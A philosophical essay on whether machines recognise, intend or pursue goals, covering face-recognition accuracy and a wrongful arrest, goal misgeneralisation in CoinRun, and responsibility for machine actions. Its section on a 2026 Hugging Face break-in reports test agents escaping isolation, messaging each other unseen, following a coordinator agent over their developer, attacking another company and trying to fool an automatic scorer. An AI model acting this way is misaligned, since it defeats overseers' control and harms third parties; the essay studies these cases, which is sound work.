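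Feser would reject the comparison at an earlier point, because he doesn't regard living things as artefacts. In discussing Kripke, he considers the suggestion that a purpose in nature determines which program the brain runs, and says that a materialist can't use it without giving up the modern conception of matter. This is a fair challenge to Dennett's talk of what "Mother Nature" had in mind, but Dennett means only that some features spread because they helped organisms to reproduce, and a materialist can accept that.

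The main disagreement is about how definite our thoughts are. Dennett concludes that where selection and our surroundings leave two interpretations equally good, there is no deeper fact about what we mean. He gives the example of people who know no chemistry and use the word "glug" for a gas they find in their marshes. All the gas they have found is methane, and nothing they have said or done settles whether the word covers only methane or a wider class of gases. If a visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it "glug", Dennett thinks there is no answer to whether they have made a mistake, and in this case he seems right.

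The speakers never had a rule for unfamiliar gases, but someone who adds seems to have a rule for unfamiliar numbers, so there may still be an answer about addition. Ross could reverse Dennett's argument: if selection can't give us a determinate thought of addition, and we do have one, then selection isn't the whole source of what we mean. Which version we should accept depends on whether we are more certain that thought is determinate or that evolution fully explains it.

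Some philosophers who believe in original intentionality think that a robot could acquire it. Fred Dretske told Dennett that we could in principle make an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was made. He thinks a state can get a definite function of its own when a creature or machine learns from experience, because its role then depends on what happened to the learner and not only on what an engineer assigned. Fodor objects that this requires a sharp line between the learning period, when the state is still acquiring its meaning, and the period afterwards, when it can be mistaken, and he questions whether learning has such a definite end.

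The objection shows that learning may not produce a perfectly definite meaning, but there is also no exact moment when a child stops learning a word and becomes able to misuse it. Dennett objects on different grounds. He argues that if learning can give a state its function, natural selection should be able to do the same for innate states over many generations. If he is right, function depends on a history in which some responses survive because of their effects, whether in one lifetime or over many. Training gives a neural network a somewhat similar history, although its engineers also choose what counts as success.

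## What a face-recognition system does

Recognising a face is less exact than addition. It also differs from addition because no engineer writes down the rules a modern system follows, so there is less reason to say its results belong to the designer's mind.

### From a photograph to a match

Suppose a camera at an office door photographs a woman and a computer compares the picture with one on file. Grother, who tests such systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual steps in *Face Recognition* (2026). A detector finds the face in the picture, and an alignment step turns and scales it so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard places. A neural network then converts the aligned face into a list of numbers, called an embedding or template. The computer compares this list with the one it made earlier from the stored picture and produces a single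 number. If that number passes a threshold, the system reports a match.

Real lists usually contain hundreds of numbers, but four are enough for an example. Say the new picture gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3) and the stored one gave (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3). A common way to compare them is to treat them as points in space and work out the distance between them:

√(0.3² + 0.4² + 0² + 0²) = √0.25 = 0.5

With the same woman, pictures and network, the door opens if the office counts any distance up to 0.6 as a match, but stays shut if the office lowers the limit to 0.4.

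Many systems give a similarity score instead of a distance, so a higher number means the faces are more alike. In one of Grother's examples, an investigator searches a database and the two best candidates score 43.1 and 42.8. The search returns nobody with the threshold at 45, but it returns both as leads if the investigator lowers the threshold to 42.

Scores from different algorithms can't be compared directly. Grother gives the results for two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 scored them at 0.4118, a strong match, and one from 2014 scored them at 0.562, a failed match. To interpret either score, we have to know how often pictures of two different people score at least that high. For the newer algorithm that happens less than once in two million comparisons, and for the older one about once in 500. To find this rate, someone has to run the algorithm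 on many pairs of pictures already known to show different people, because it can't be worked out from a single comparison.

### What people supply

| Stage | What the mechanism fixes | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and alignment | Which parts of a picture it treats as faces | Which faces are worth searching for |
| Conversion to numbers | Which list each picture produces | The training pictures, their labels and the training objective |
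| Comparison | The distance or score | The choice of measure |
| Threshold | Whether the score passes | Where the threshold lies |
| Match | Which signal the system sends | That the signal means "same person", and what to do about it |

Grother says that the system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy". A strict threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more people who should get in, and the right balance for a phone may be wrong for a border. In one test, NIST (2019) used the threshold at which an algorithm had wrongly matched 3 in every 100,000 pairs of police photographs of different people. Once set, the threshold is as much a part of the machine as its wiring. Moving it changes who gets in, unlike relabelling a logic gate, which leaves the machine's behaviour the same.

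The first row of the table has also caused trouble in practice. NIST (2021) removed some pictures from its test sets, including faces in tattoos, on T-shirts and in photographs hanging on a wall behind the person. A detector that picks out the face on a T-shirt has found something with two eyes, a nose and a mouth. It was wrong only because the picture's label named the person wearing the shirt. After the change, every algorithm missed fewer people, although none had improved.

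Wrong labels can also cause a correct answer to be counted as an error. If one man is in a database under two names, a good algorithm will give his two pictures a high score, and the test will count this as a false match. Grother lists such mislabelled identities among the reasons supposedly different people get high scores. This illustrates Kripke's point about malfunction, because the same output changes from a mistake to a success when a clerk corrects the records.

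The other reasons he lists are twins and siblings. Consider two things that a match might mean:

- the pictures show the same person
- the pictures show the same person or that person's identical twin

If the training pictures include no twins, a high score could mean either "same person" or "similar looks", and both meanings would fit everything the network has learned from. This is like plus and quus, except that cases where the two meanings differ are easy to find, since about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins. A full description of the network would tell us how it scores any pair of twins, but not whether the score is correct. A high score for twin sisters is a mistake if the office wanted to admit only one of them, but not if a photographer only wants to sort a family's pictures by looks. People settled which meaning applies when they decided what the system was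 for. NIST (2022) assumed the first meaning when it tested how well algorithms tell twins apart.

### How accurate are they?

NIST tests face-recognition algorithms on two tasks. In verification, an algorithm compares one picture with another, as at the office door. In identification, it searches a database for the person in a picture.

NIST has run its verification test on more than 350 algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in the March 2026 edition, the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs failed to match 1.08% of pairs of photographs of the same person, at a threshold that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people.

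ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that a search algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% at a false positive rate of 0.001. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithms consistent performance in NIST tests* reports that in August 2025, an algorithm from the American company ROC searched a database of 1.6 million faces and failed to rank the right person first in just under "0.001 percent" of searches. The percent label is probably a mistake, because NIST normally writes these rates as proportions, and a proportion of 0.001 is 0.1%, which is much closer to NEC's result.

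These averages hide large differences between groups. Grother shows the results of one verification algorithm for men aged 20 to 35, with the same threshold for everyone. Two different men from Eastern Europe had about a 1 in 24,000 chance of a false match, compared with about 1 in 1,550 for two men from West Africa. The machine sends the same signal in both cases, but the signal is much weaker evidence about the West African men.

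### What training selects

No engineer tells the network to measure the gap between the eyes. In one common method of training, a program takes three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and works out an error:

error = distance between the two pictures of one person − distance between pictures of different people + margin (or 0, if this comes out negative)

If the first distance is 0.9, the second 0.7 and the margin 0.2, the error is 0.4. The program adjusts the network to reduce the error, then moves on to the next three pictures. After millions of rounds, pictures with the same label usually produce lists that are close together. The engineers choose the pictures, the formula and the layout of the network, but not what the third number in the list responds to, which may be something there is no word for.

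This history may give the network a function of its own, as Millikan thinks natural selection gave one to the heart. Training is more like learning than breeding, because the program calculates how to improve a single network, whereas animals with slightly different hearts competed and some of them died out. But each connection has its present strength because of its past effects on the error, which is the kind of history Millikan requires. So some part of the network may have the function of responding to the shape of an eyebrow, even though nobody at the company ever thought about eyebrows.

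Training can even produce functions that the designers would have rejected. Church Life Journal's *The Application of Bernard Lonergan's Cognitional Structure in Ethical AI* describes a program that Amazon built to rank job applicants. It learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and by 2015 the engineers had noticed that it marked down any résumé containing the word "women's", which nobody had asked it to do. If marking down that word helped the program agree with its training data, then on an account like Millikan's, some part of the program had the function of marking it down. But the engineers wanted to find good applicants, so by their standard the program was making a mistake, and Amazon scrapped it.

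A defender of selected functions can reply that Amazon developed the program as a whole to find good applicants, so the harmful part did its own job without serving the larger one, as some parts of bodies do. But this reply makes the larger function depend on what Amazon wanted, which is the designer's purpose again. Face recognition raises the same problem. The training program rewards the network for agreeing with the labels, even when they are wrong. If half the labels are wrong, the history of training can't explain why the network ought to have ignored the wrong ones.

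Face recognisers also respond to things other than the face. Grother describes an algorithm that gave a high score to two different people when it compared pictures of 32 by 24 pixels. A picture that size has 768 pixels, whereas an electronic passport photograph has about 300,000. So little of anyone's features survives in 768 pixels that much of the score must have come from something else, perhaps from what shrinking a picture does to any face. In general, such small pictures raised the rate of false matches at a given threshold. Grother also found more false matches when people turned their heads to the side. These higher rates, more than the single pair, suggest that the score partly reflects the picture and not only the person in it.

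It is hard to judge such a network's response to a tiny picture by the network's history. If the training set contained no tiny pictures, the network's response to them played no part in how it came to be, so by its history the high score was neither correct nor incorrect. Engineers deal with such cases by stating the conditions in which they expect a system to work, such as a face turned no more than 5 degrees to either side. Grother calls these limits the "capture envelope". They resemble the normal operating conditions in Stabler's account of computing, which people also set. Engineers also change the limits. By 2026, algorithms could use a photograph of Grother in full profile to find his 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people.

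### The scanner and the dog

One might argue that the scanner doesn't recognise anyone, because nothing in its circuits determines whether it detects "the same person" or "the same person or their twin". On this view, its outputs have no definite content, and any recognising must be done by the people who use it.

This argument applies to dogs as well. A dog knows its owner at the door, but it would greet the owner's identical twin just as warmly if the twin looked, sounded and smelled the same. Feser accepts that a dog's brain processes are indeterminate in this way, which was the point of his example about meat. But he counts perception and desire as bodily and applies Ross's argument only to thinking with concepts, so he doesn't infer that the dog only simulates wanting its dinner. If a dog can recognise its owner without any determinate thought, the lack of determinate thought can't be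 what stops the scanner from recognising her.

Defining recognition as taking somebody *as* somebody isn't enough to exclude the scanner. Feser discusses the view that we always think of a thing under some aspect, for example as an apple or as a snack. He agrees with the philosopher Tim Crane that this needn't involve concepts, because pains and other sensations also have an aspect, and animals without concepts feel pain. The dog can presumably take the woman at the door as familiar without having the concept of a person. So someone who wants to exclude the scanner has to find something else that it lacks.

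Feser's own view offers two possible reasons why the scanner would fail to recognise faces. One is that it lacks life, or more exactly sensation. He says that for an Aristotelian, living things differ in kind from lifeless ones, and creatures that can sense differ in kind from those that can't, though all of them are wholly material. On this account, the scanner doesn't recognise faces because it doesn't see anything. That may well be true, just as few people think that a coin detector feels the quarters it tells from other coins. But the examples of quus and the twins don't support this claim about sensation.

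The Aristotelian view also leaves more room for machines than one might expect. Feser explains that modern philosophers came to think of sensation as immaterial because they had already decided that matter has no colour, warmth or purpose. If a rose is only colourless particles, and so is a brain, the red we see seems to be in neither. Aristotelians never accepted that picture of matter, so they don't have this reason to place sensation outside the body. If sensing needs only the right sort of body, we can ask whether somebody could build one. To rule this out, Feser would have to argue that nothing people make could be alive, or that no artefact could have the required kind of nature.

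The other candidate is the claim that a scanner is an artefact whose ends come from outside. A dog watches for its owner because it wants food and company, while a scanner has no reason of its own to watch for anyone. This difference is real, but listing what people supplied doesn't prove it. Suppose a trainer teaches a police dog to sit when two cloths carry the same person's scent. The trainer prepares the cloths, decides which pairs count as the same, rewards the right answers and chooses how sure the dog must be before it sits. People supply nearly everything in the right-hand column of the table, yet the dog does the smelling, and only the meaning of its sitting down comes from the trainer.

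Anyone who holds the maker claim about scanners therefore has to add that the dog had a sense of smell and ends of its own before training, while the untrained network had neither. I think this is right about present scanners. But it depends on the Aristotelian contrast between natures and arrangements, which a materialist rejects, and not on anything Ross showed about functions. Without that contrast, the scanner still sorts faces by a process entirely within it, and only the label "same person" comes from outside it.

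### Robert Williams

In January 2020, police officers in Detroit judged that the man in a photograph was a thief, a judgment that neither the dog nor the scanner makes. They arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face-recognition match.

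Someone had stolen watches from a shop, and the police had footage from its security camera. According to Michigan Public's *Farmington Hills man sues Detroit police after being wrongly IDed* (2021), Williams's lawsuit described the video as grainy and badly lit, with no clear view of the thief's face. Detroit officers sent an image from it to the Michigan State Police for a search, which turned up an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. The Root's *How This Detroit Man’s Lawsuit Could Change Police Use of Facial Recognition* adds that the police then put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a man who had not witnessed the theft. (The article misdates the arrest to 2018.)

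A face-recognition search compares a picture with other pictures and ranks them by likeness. The resulting list shows only which faces on file are most similar, and the search uses no information about watches or theft. Church Life Journal's statement that an AI "claimed he was the culprit" therefore gives the software too much credit and the police too little blame. Grother explains that a system for police investigations commonly returns a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the wanted person isn't in the database, it still returns that many people, all of them wrong, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in such cases at 100%.

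People supplied the assumptions that the thief was in the database and that the resemblance was close enough to count despite the poor picture. In the line-up, they treated a stranger's opinion about the same footage as independent evidence. A detective then applied for a warrant. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, sets out the allegation that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving things out of the application. The suit also complained that the city had no policy on using the technology. At some point in this process, people went from thinking that Williams looked like the thief to treating him as the thief, and no threshold in the software corresponds to that step.

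Detroit settled in 2024 and agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a search result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one (ACLU, *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*). The line-up rule is sensible because a search picks out the people in a large database who look most like the suspect, so a witness who then chooses one of them has mostly confirmed that the search found a good likeness.

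A person could check every result, but people are not very good at this. Grother says algorithms are far better than humans at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the human is tired or untrained. He thinks people may do better at ruling somebody out, for instance by noticing a small mark that appears in only one picture.

An investigator's main advantage over a face-recognition program is that she can consider evidence beyond the two pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours over a carjacking. The surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A program that compares faces does not use that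 fact, but any officer who watched the footage and then met Woodruff had enough evidence to let her go.

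## Machines that act on goals

A face-recognition program produces a score and stops. Other machines keep working towards a result and adjust when something gets in the way, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it hits a chair. If a calculator's sums belong to its designer's mind, perhaps such a machine's goals do too.

*Validity Is What You Need* (2025) separates two senses of the word "agent". In computer science, an agent is roughly a system that pursues goals without step-by-step instructions. In law and economics, an agent acts for somebody else, called the principal, as an estate agent acts for a homeowner. An estate agent is an agent in both senses, because she also has her own aims, such as earning a commission. The dispute about machines is whether they ever have goals other than their principals'.

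### Derived agency

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, examines the view that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, much as the figures on a calculator get their meaning from people. In outline, the argument is:

1. To act in its own right, a thing must be able to form intentions.
2. A machine's design completely determines its purpose and function.
3. So any intentions we find in a machine are ones that its designer gave it.
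4. So the machine doesn't act in its own right, and its agency is at most derived.

Defenders of this view add that it makes no difference if the machine surprises its designer. A chess program may find a move its programmer would never have thought of, but the move still serves the aim she gave the program, which was to win.

To support the argument's claim that a machine couldn't form intentions for itself, Berkich draws on a 1981 article by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. She held that to intend something is to think, with approval, "I shall do it", and that no description can replace the word "I". Oedipus, for example, can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. Baker thought that first-person thinking requires self-consciousness, and that no amount of third-person information is enough for it. A machine only transforms information according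 to rules, so in her view it can't have intentions.

Berkich replies that Baker's requirements for intention are too strict. He prefers Donald Davidson's account, on which someone acts intentionally if she favours some result, believes that her action will bring it about, and acts because of these attitudes, which must cause the action in the right way. Suppose Smith wants to go to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. If a hijacker diverts it to England, Smith gets what he wanted, but only by luck. Davidson's account does not mention the thought "I shall". Smith must believe that he himself will get to London, but Berkich argues that a system can represent itself without being conscious of itself. He adds that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would probably die. Baker herself later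 allowed that infants and dogs have a simpler first-person perspective. For example, a dog that wants its bone digs where it buried the bone, without having a concept of itself.

Berkich also thinks Baker's idea of programming was too narrow. He describes a toy car that takes notched plastic disks, each of which sends it along a fixed route. The programmer would supply everything if every program were like a disk, but machines can also learn by trial and error or gather information through sensors. Some programs even come about through random changes and selection, so strictly speaking they have no programmer. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received a destination from mission control, but they mapped the obstacles and slopes and chose the route themselves. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and he admits that someone still has to show that computers can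 have attitudes such as beliefs.

His reply succeeds against the claim that everything a machine does comes from its designer. But the rovers chose only the means, and people chose the goal. That may not matter, since a courier's employer decides where the parcel goes, and the courier still intends to take it there. A defender of derived agency can reply that the courier has her own reason for accepting the job, such as her wages, whereas the rover could not accept or refuse. I think that is a fair answer about the rover, but it leaves open whether a machine could acquire a goal that nobody gave it.

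### Do people always supply the ends?

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in 2025, says that AI systems may follow paths nobody can reconstruct but "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". It warns in the same paragraph that people may lose control of machines as the machines learn more independently. This warning would be easier to understand if machines could also acquire goals that nobody assigned. If they can't, the danger must come from the means machines use or from goals that people have stated badly.

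Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, gives an Aristotelian reason for the Vatican's claim. Natural things have ends within them, he says, while an AI system has only "teleonomy", a biologist's term for behaviour directed by a program. He considers the objection that a learning system might develop ends of its own, such as a text editor that corrects spelling from a dictionary and then begins to search for words the dictionary lacks. He answers that any new ends depend on the ones engineers introduced. He also says that an AI system is an aggregate of parts, so its goals can't be intrinsic to it as an animal's are. But he allows that a machine might have "machine" virtues, such as the prudence of a medical system that reliably chooses suitable treatments.

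The first of these answers is weak, because a child's ends are still hers even though they also depend on what her parents did. The second is better but relies entirely on the Aristotelian contrast between natures and arrangements. The term "teleonomy" doesn't help Tabaczek either, because he needs to separate animals from computers, and Ernst Mayr, the biologist he quotes, classed them together. Mayr used the term for living things, but he held that an animal's behaviour, so far as it comes from its genes, is no more and no less purposive than a programmed computer's.

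### Treating a machine as an agent

In what Dennett calls the intentional stance, we treat something as having beliefs and goals and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given them. If this reliably works, he thinks, there is no deeper question about whether the thing really has goals. The stance is useless for predicting what a rock will do. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but we can predict its behavior just as well from how its metal strip works. We would find it hard to predict what a robot that plans its route will do without mentioning where it is trying to go.

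In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from Dennett's puzzle of how to decide which things are agents. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that we can measure it only relative to a frame of reference. For instance, whether a thermostat steers the temperature may depend on whether we count the boiler as part of it. This would make agency like the choice between describing a logic gate as AND or as OR, where the physics limits the possible descriptions but doesn't select one. A critic can reply that her wanting lunch isn't relative to anybody's frame. Dennett's approach tells us when it is useful to speak of goals, but she thinks that wanting something is more than being usefully described as having a goal.

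Reinforcement learning provides another argument for machine agency, based on how a machine came to behave as it does. A program tries actions in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it has done. It then changes itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which the philosopher Patrick Butlin co-wrote, treats this as one possible route to robust agency in machines, partly because reinforcement learning is also central to human and animal agency. The report connects intentional agency with planning, memory and learning, and a more demanding, reflective kind of agency with introspection. One program it cites as an example is AdA, which practised on so many different tasks that it learned to pick up new ones from a few examples.

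The mathematics shows how a program can head for a goal when nobody has told it the route. Many such programs estimate how good each situation is, using a formula named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

value of a situation = the highest available total of (reward for an action + γ × value of the situation it leads to)

Here γ (gamma) is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, and reaching a coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the game. The value is 10 one step from the coin, 0.9 × 10 = 9 two steps away, and 8.1 three steps away. A program that always moves to the neighbouring situation with the highest value will therefore walk to the coin.

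The argument for calling this agency is that the program acts as it does because of what its earlier actions led to, whereas a stone rolls downhill regardless of what happened the last time it rolled. But the engineer wrote the rule that gives 10 for the coin, so a defender of derived agency can say that the goal is the engineer's and the program has only discovered the means.

### The coin and the wall

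In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what a program learns from such a reward. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

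The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The program often picked up the coin on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the program got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained program may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

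The program might have been heading for the end wall, rather than for the coin or simply to the right. It had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the value of each situation during training. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference. So the researchers made a wall that the character could pass through.

| Situation | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the wall | If the goal is to move right | What the program did |
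|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin next to the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Ran to the end |
| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Usually ran to the end |
| Wall that the character can pass through | Looks for the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall | Went through all 114 times |

So the critic favoured the wall while the actor favoured moving right. If we have to name one goal for the whole program, the actor's is the better choice, because the actor produces the behaviour.

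Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the program much more likely to go for it. In a replication by another team, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

### How far CoinRun resembles quus

During training, "reach the coin" and "move right" required the same behaviour, just as plus and quus give the same answers for small numbers. So the engineer's formula and everything that happened in training, including the rewards, were consistent with a goal she didn't have in mind.

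The similarity ends once training is over. Ross chose rivals to addition that differ from it only in cases nobody will ever reach, whereas the researchers could separate the two goals just by moving a coin. The rewards fit both goals, but the trained network was disposed to run past the coin before anyone tested it, so somebody with a complete description of the network could in principle have predicted the result.

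However, no series of tests would exclude every rival account of the goal. The character always starts on the left, so the tests haven't yet distinguished "move right" from "move away from the start", and someone could invent a goal that changes after a million levels. Ross could therefore say that the program's goal is indeterminate too. But Feser allows that a dog's desire for meat is indeterminate in this way, so the remaining rivals don't show that the program lacks a goal.

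Kripke's point about malfunction also applies. We could say that the program's goal was always the coin and that it malfunctioned whenever it ran past. This reasonably describes what the program was *for*, since its makers wanted it to collect coins, just as we say that the Pentium divided badly. But it predicts the program's behavior poorly, because we would keep expecting it to go for the coin.

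The chess program surprises its designer by the means it chooses, while the CoinRun program surprised its makers by its goal. The derived-agency argument does not distinguish between these two kinds of surprise. The makers caused the CoinRun program to run to the right, but they never gave it that goal in the way that people give a figure its meaning. The Vatican's claim that AI systems ultimately pursue the goals we assign is therefore false of this program, unless "pursue" means only that the program was built for some purpose.

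In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a program learned to treat a means as an end. It earned rewards for opening chests, and needed a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more rewards. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the program went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. It sometimes even got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. So it is too simple to say that people supply the ends and machines work out the means.

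Someone might still object that moving right is a habit and not a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell the difference. They compare two explanations of a path that a program takes:

- As an agent: for each possible goal, multiply the probability of the goal by the probability that something pursuing it would take this path, and add up the results.
- As a device: do the same with fixed rules for moving, in place of goals.

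If the first total is larger, the program counts as goal-directed. In a small grid world, a program that went to where its target used to be counted as an agent with a probability of 0.9999. For a program that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, the probability was only 0.067. This method quantifies Dennett's stance and shares its limits. The result depends on which goals we list and how likely we think each one is beforehand, and the researchers admit that such a list is hard to draw up for anything complicated. They ran the calculation on the grid, not on CoinRun. Even a probability of 0.9999 means only that goals explain the path better than rules do, not that the program wants anything.

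### The break-in at Hugging Face

CoinRun is a simple video game, and the program that played it had no way to produce a written account of what it was doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and left long written records of their reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

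OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was instructed to break into a target by only one route. For many targets that route didn't work, which the test's designers had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

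The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the codes that counted as proof of success. But they believed that the scorer would also check how each agent had got its code, so they kept working for days to get around that check. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

It is hard to explain this without mentioning beliefs and goals. The agents kept going when they already had what they needed, and the natural explanation is that they were wrong about the scorer. Davidson's account of intention calls for this kind of explanation, and Dennett would say it is enough. A sceptic can answer that we also say a phone "thinks" it is still in another time zone, and that a written train of thought may not have caused the behaviour, in which case Davidson's condition isn't met. The evidence is also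 limited, because the records were so long that METR relied on other AI systems to read most of them. METR warns that these systems made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

As in CoinRun, the skills served an end that no designer intended. But nobody has run a test comparable to moving the coin, so we don't know what that end was. The agents may have been trying to pass their own tasks, to beat scorers in general, or to help one another. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the results, which suggests that they weren't pursuing only their own scores. But many of these agents had less to lose because they had little of their budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

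The agents didn't all behave alike. A reader's comment on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quotes a passage about an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

The break-in also complicates the legal sense of "agent". One agent became a coordinator and assigned work to hundreds of others, some of which passed it on. In a random sample of 30 agents examined by METR's team, nine had received assignments that originated with this coordinator. If those nine were acting for a principal, their immediate principal was another program, and its instructions conflicted with OpenAI's.

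### A defective instrument?

Someone who thinks machines are only tools can say that the agents were defective tools. A saw with bent teeth may stray from the line, but we don't conclude that it has plans of its own.

Calling the saw defective leads to an explanation, because we can point to its teeth. We can likewise use the Pentium's bad table cells to explain its wrong quotients, predict which other divisions will fail, and identify what Intel needed to change. Nobody has yet published an account like that for the agents. METR's team traces how impossible tasks gave the agents a motive to cheat and a shared software store gave them a way to meet, and one OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. But the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. So for now, calling the agents defective only restates that they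 did what OpenAI didn't want.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that a fuller inquiry would have to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. Good answers could make "defective" a real explanation of the misbehaviour.

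Even then, the explanation might not show that the agents were mere instruments. If investigators found that training had rewarded agents for fooling scorers, we would understand the agents as we understand a guard dog whose trainer rewarded biting, where the dog still does the biting itself.

The agents also differ from a bent saw, which cuts badly, because they did difficult things well but for the wrong goal. They adapted more than a rifle with a crooked sight, to which a defender could compare them because it shoots accurately at the wrong spot. The rifle misses in the same direction each time, whereas the agents dropped methods that failed and tried others to get the same result. They therefore fit Aquinas's looser sense of "instrument", which covers things that also move themselves, better than his strict one. Aquinas had living things in mind, however, and Tabaczek would say that a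 program only imitates their self-movement.

### Who is responsible?

If the agents were only instruments, no machine was to blame for the break-in. That alone wouldn't show that OpenAI was responsible, because we still wouldn't know which people were to blame, or how much.

Johnson, in *Computer systems*, a 2006 article on computer ethics, argues that computers are moral entities but not, by themselves, moral agents. On the traditional account she uses, an action begins with mental states inside the agent, including an intention to act. These mental states cause an outward movement that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. She thinks computers can meet all of these conditions except the first. Two men may have the same beliefs and desires about a woman, but only one decides to shoot her, and Johnson attributes the difference to his freedom. She considers whether a learning machine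 might be free because its behaviour isn't fully determined, but says we can't know whether this would be like human freedom. This is a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents, but it doesn't support her much stronger conclusion that they can never be.

Johnson's account of how people share in what machines do doesn't depend on this conclusion. She describes a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill the child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She says the designer, user and device act together in such a case. She applies the same reasoning to a program that breaks into computers and learns better methods as it goes, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn". Not knowing exactly what it will do doesn't excuse its designer and user, because they took a risk by making and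 launching it.

This makes ignorance a weaker excuse, but Johnson's three-part scheme doesn't tell us how to divide the blame. Several groups contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. Some people trained the models, others ran the test or set up the isolation that failed, and the test's makers included tasks that nobody could complete. Somebody had also left working passwords for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. A court or an inquiry would ask what each of them could have foreseen. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If the people who ran the July test knew this, they had more reason to expect trouble, but METR's investigation didn't cover those earlier events.

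The Vatican's note has a similar gap. It says that only a human being is truly a moral agent, and that when a learning system goes wrong, it can be difficult to determine who is responsible. Its advice on organising the use of AI is that ultimate responsibility should rest with human decision-makers, and it says that developers and users share this responsibility. Lyceum Institute's *Consensus on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from a Thomist seminar, gives similar advice. It rejects both the view that AI is a neutral instrument and the view that it is an autonomous super-agent, and says that responsibility should remain clearly attributable to persons. Institutions can follow this advice by naming someone in advance who must answer for a system. If they haven't, knowing that machines aren't moral agents won't be enough to identify who is responsible afterwards.

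Accepting that a machine is an agent wouldn't settle who is responsible for what it does either. A dog acts for its own ends, but we still hold its owner responsible when it bites, and we don't blame the dog as we would a person. An employer may have to pay for harm an employee caused on purpose. So OpenAI could owe Hugging Face something even if its agents had goals of their own and none of its staff deserved blame. Whoever took the risk can have a duty to put things right, while blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done about it.
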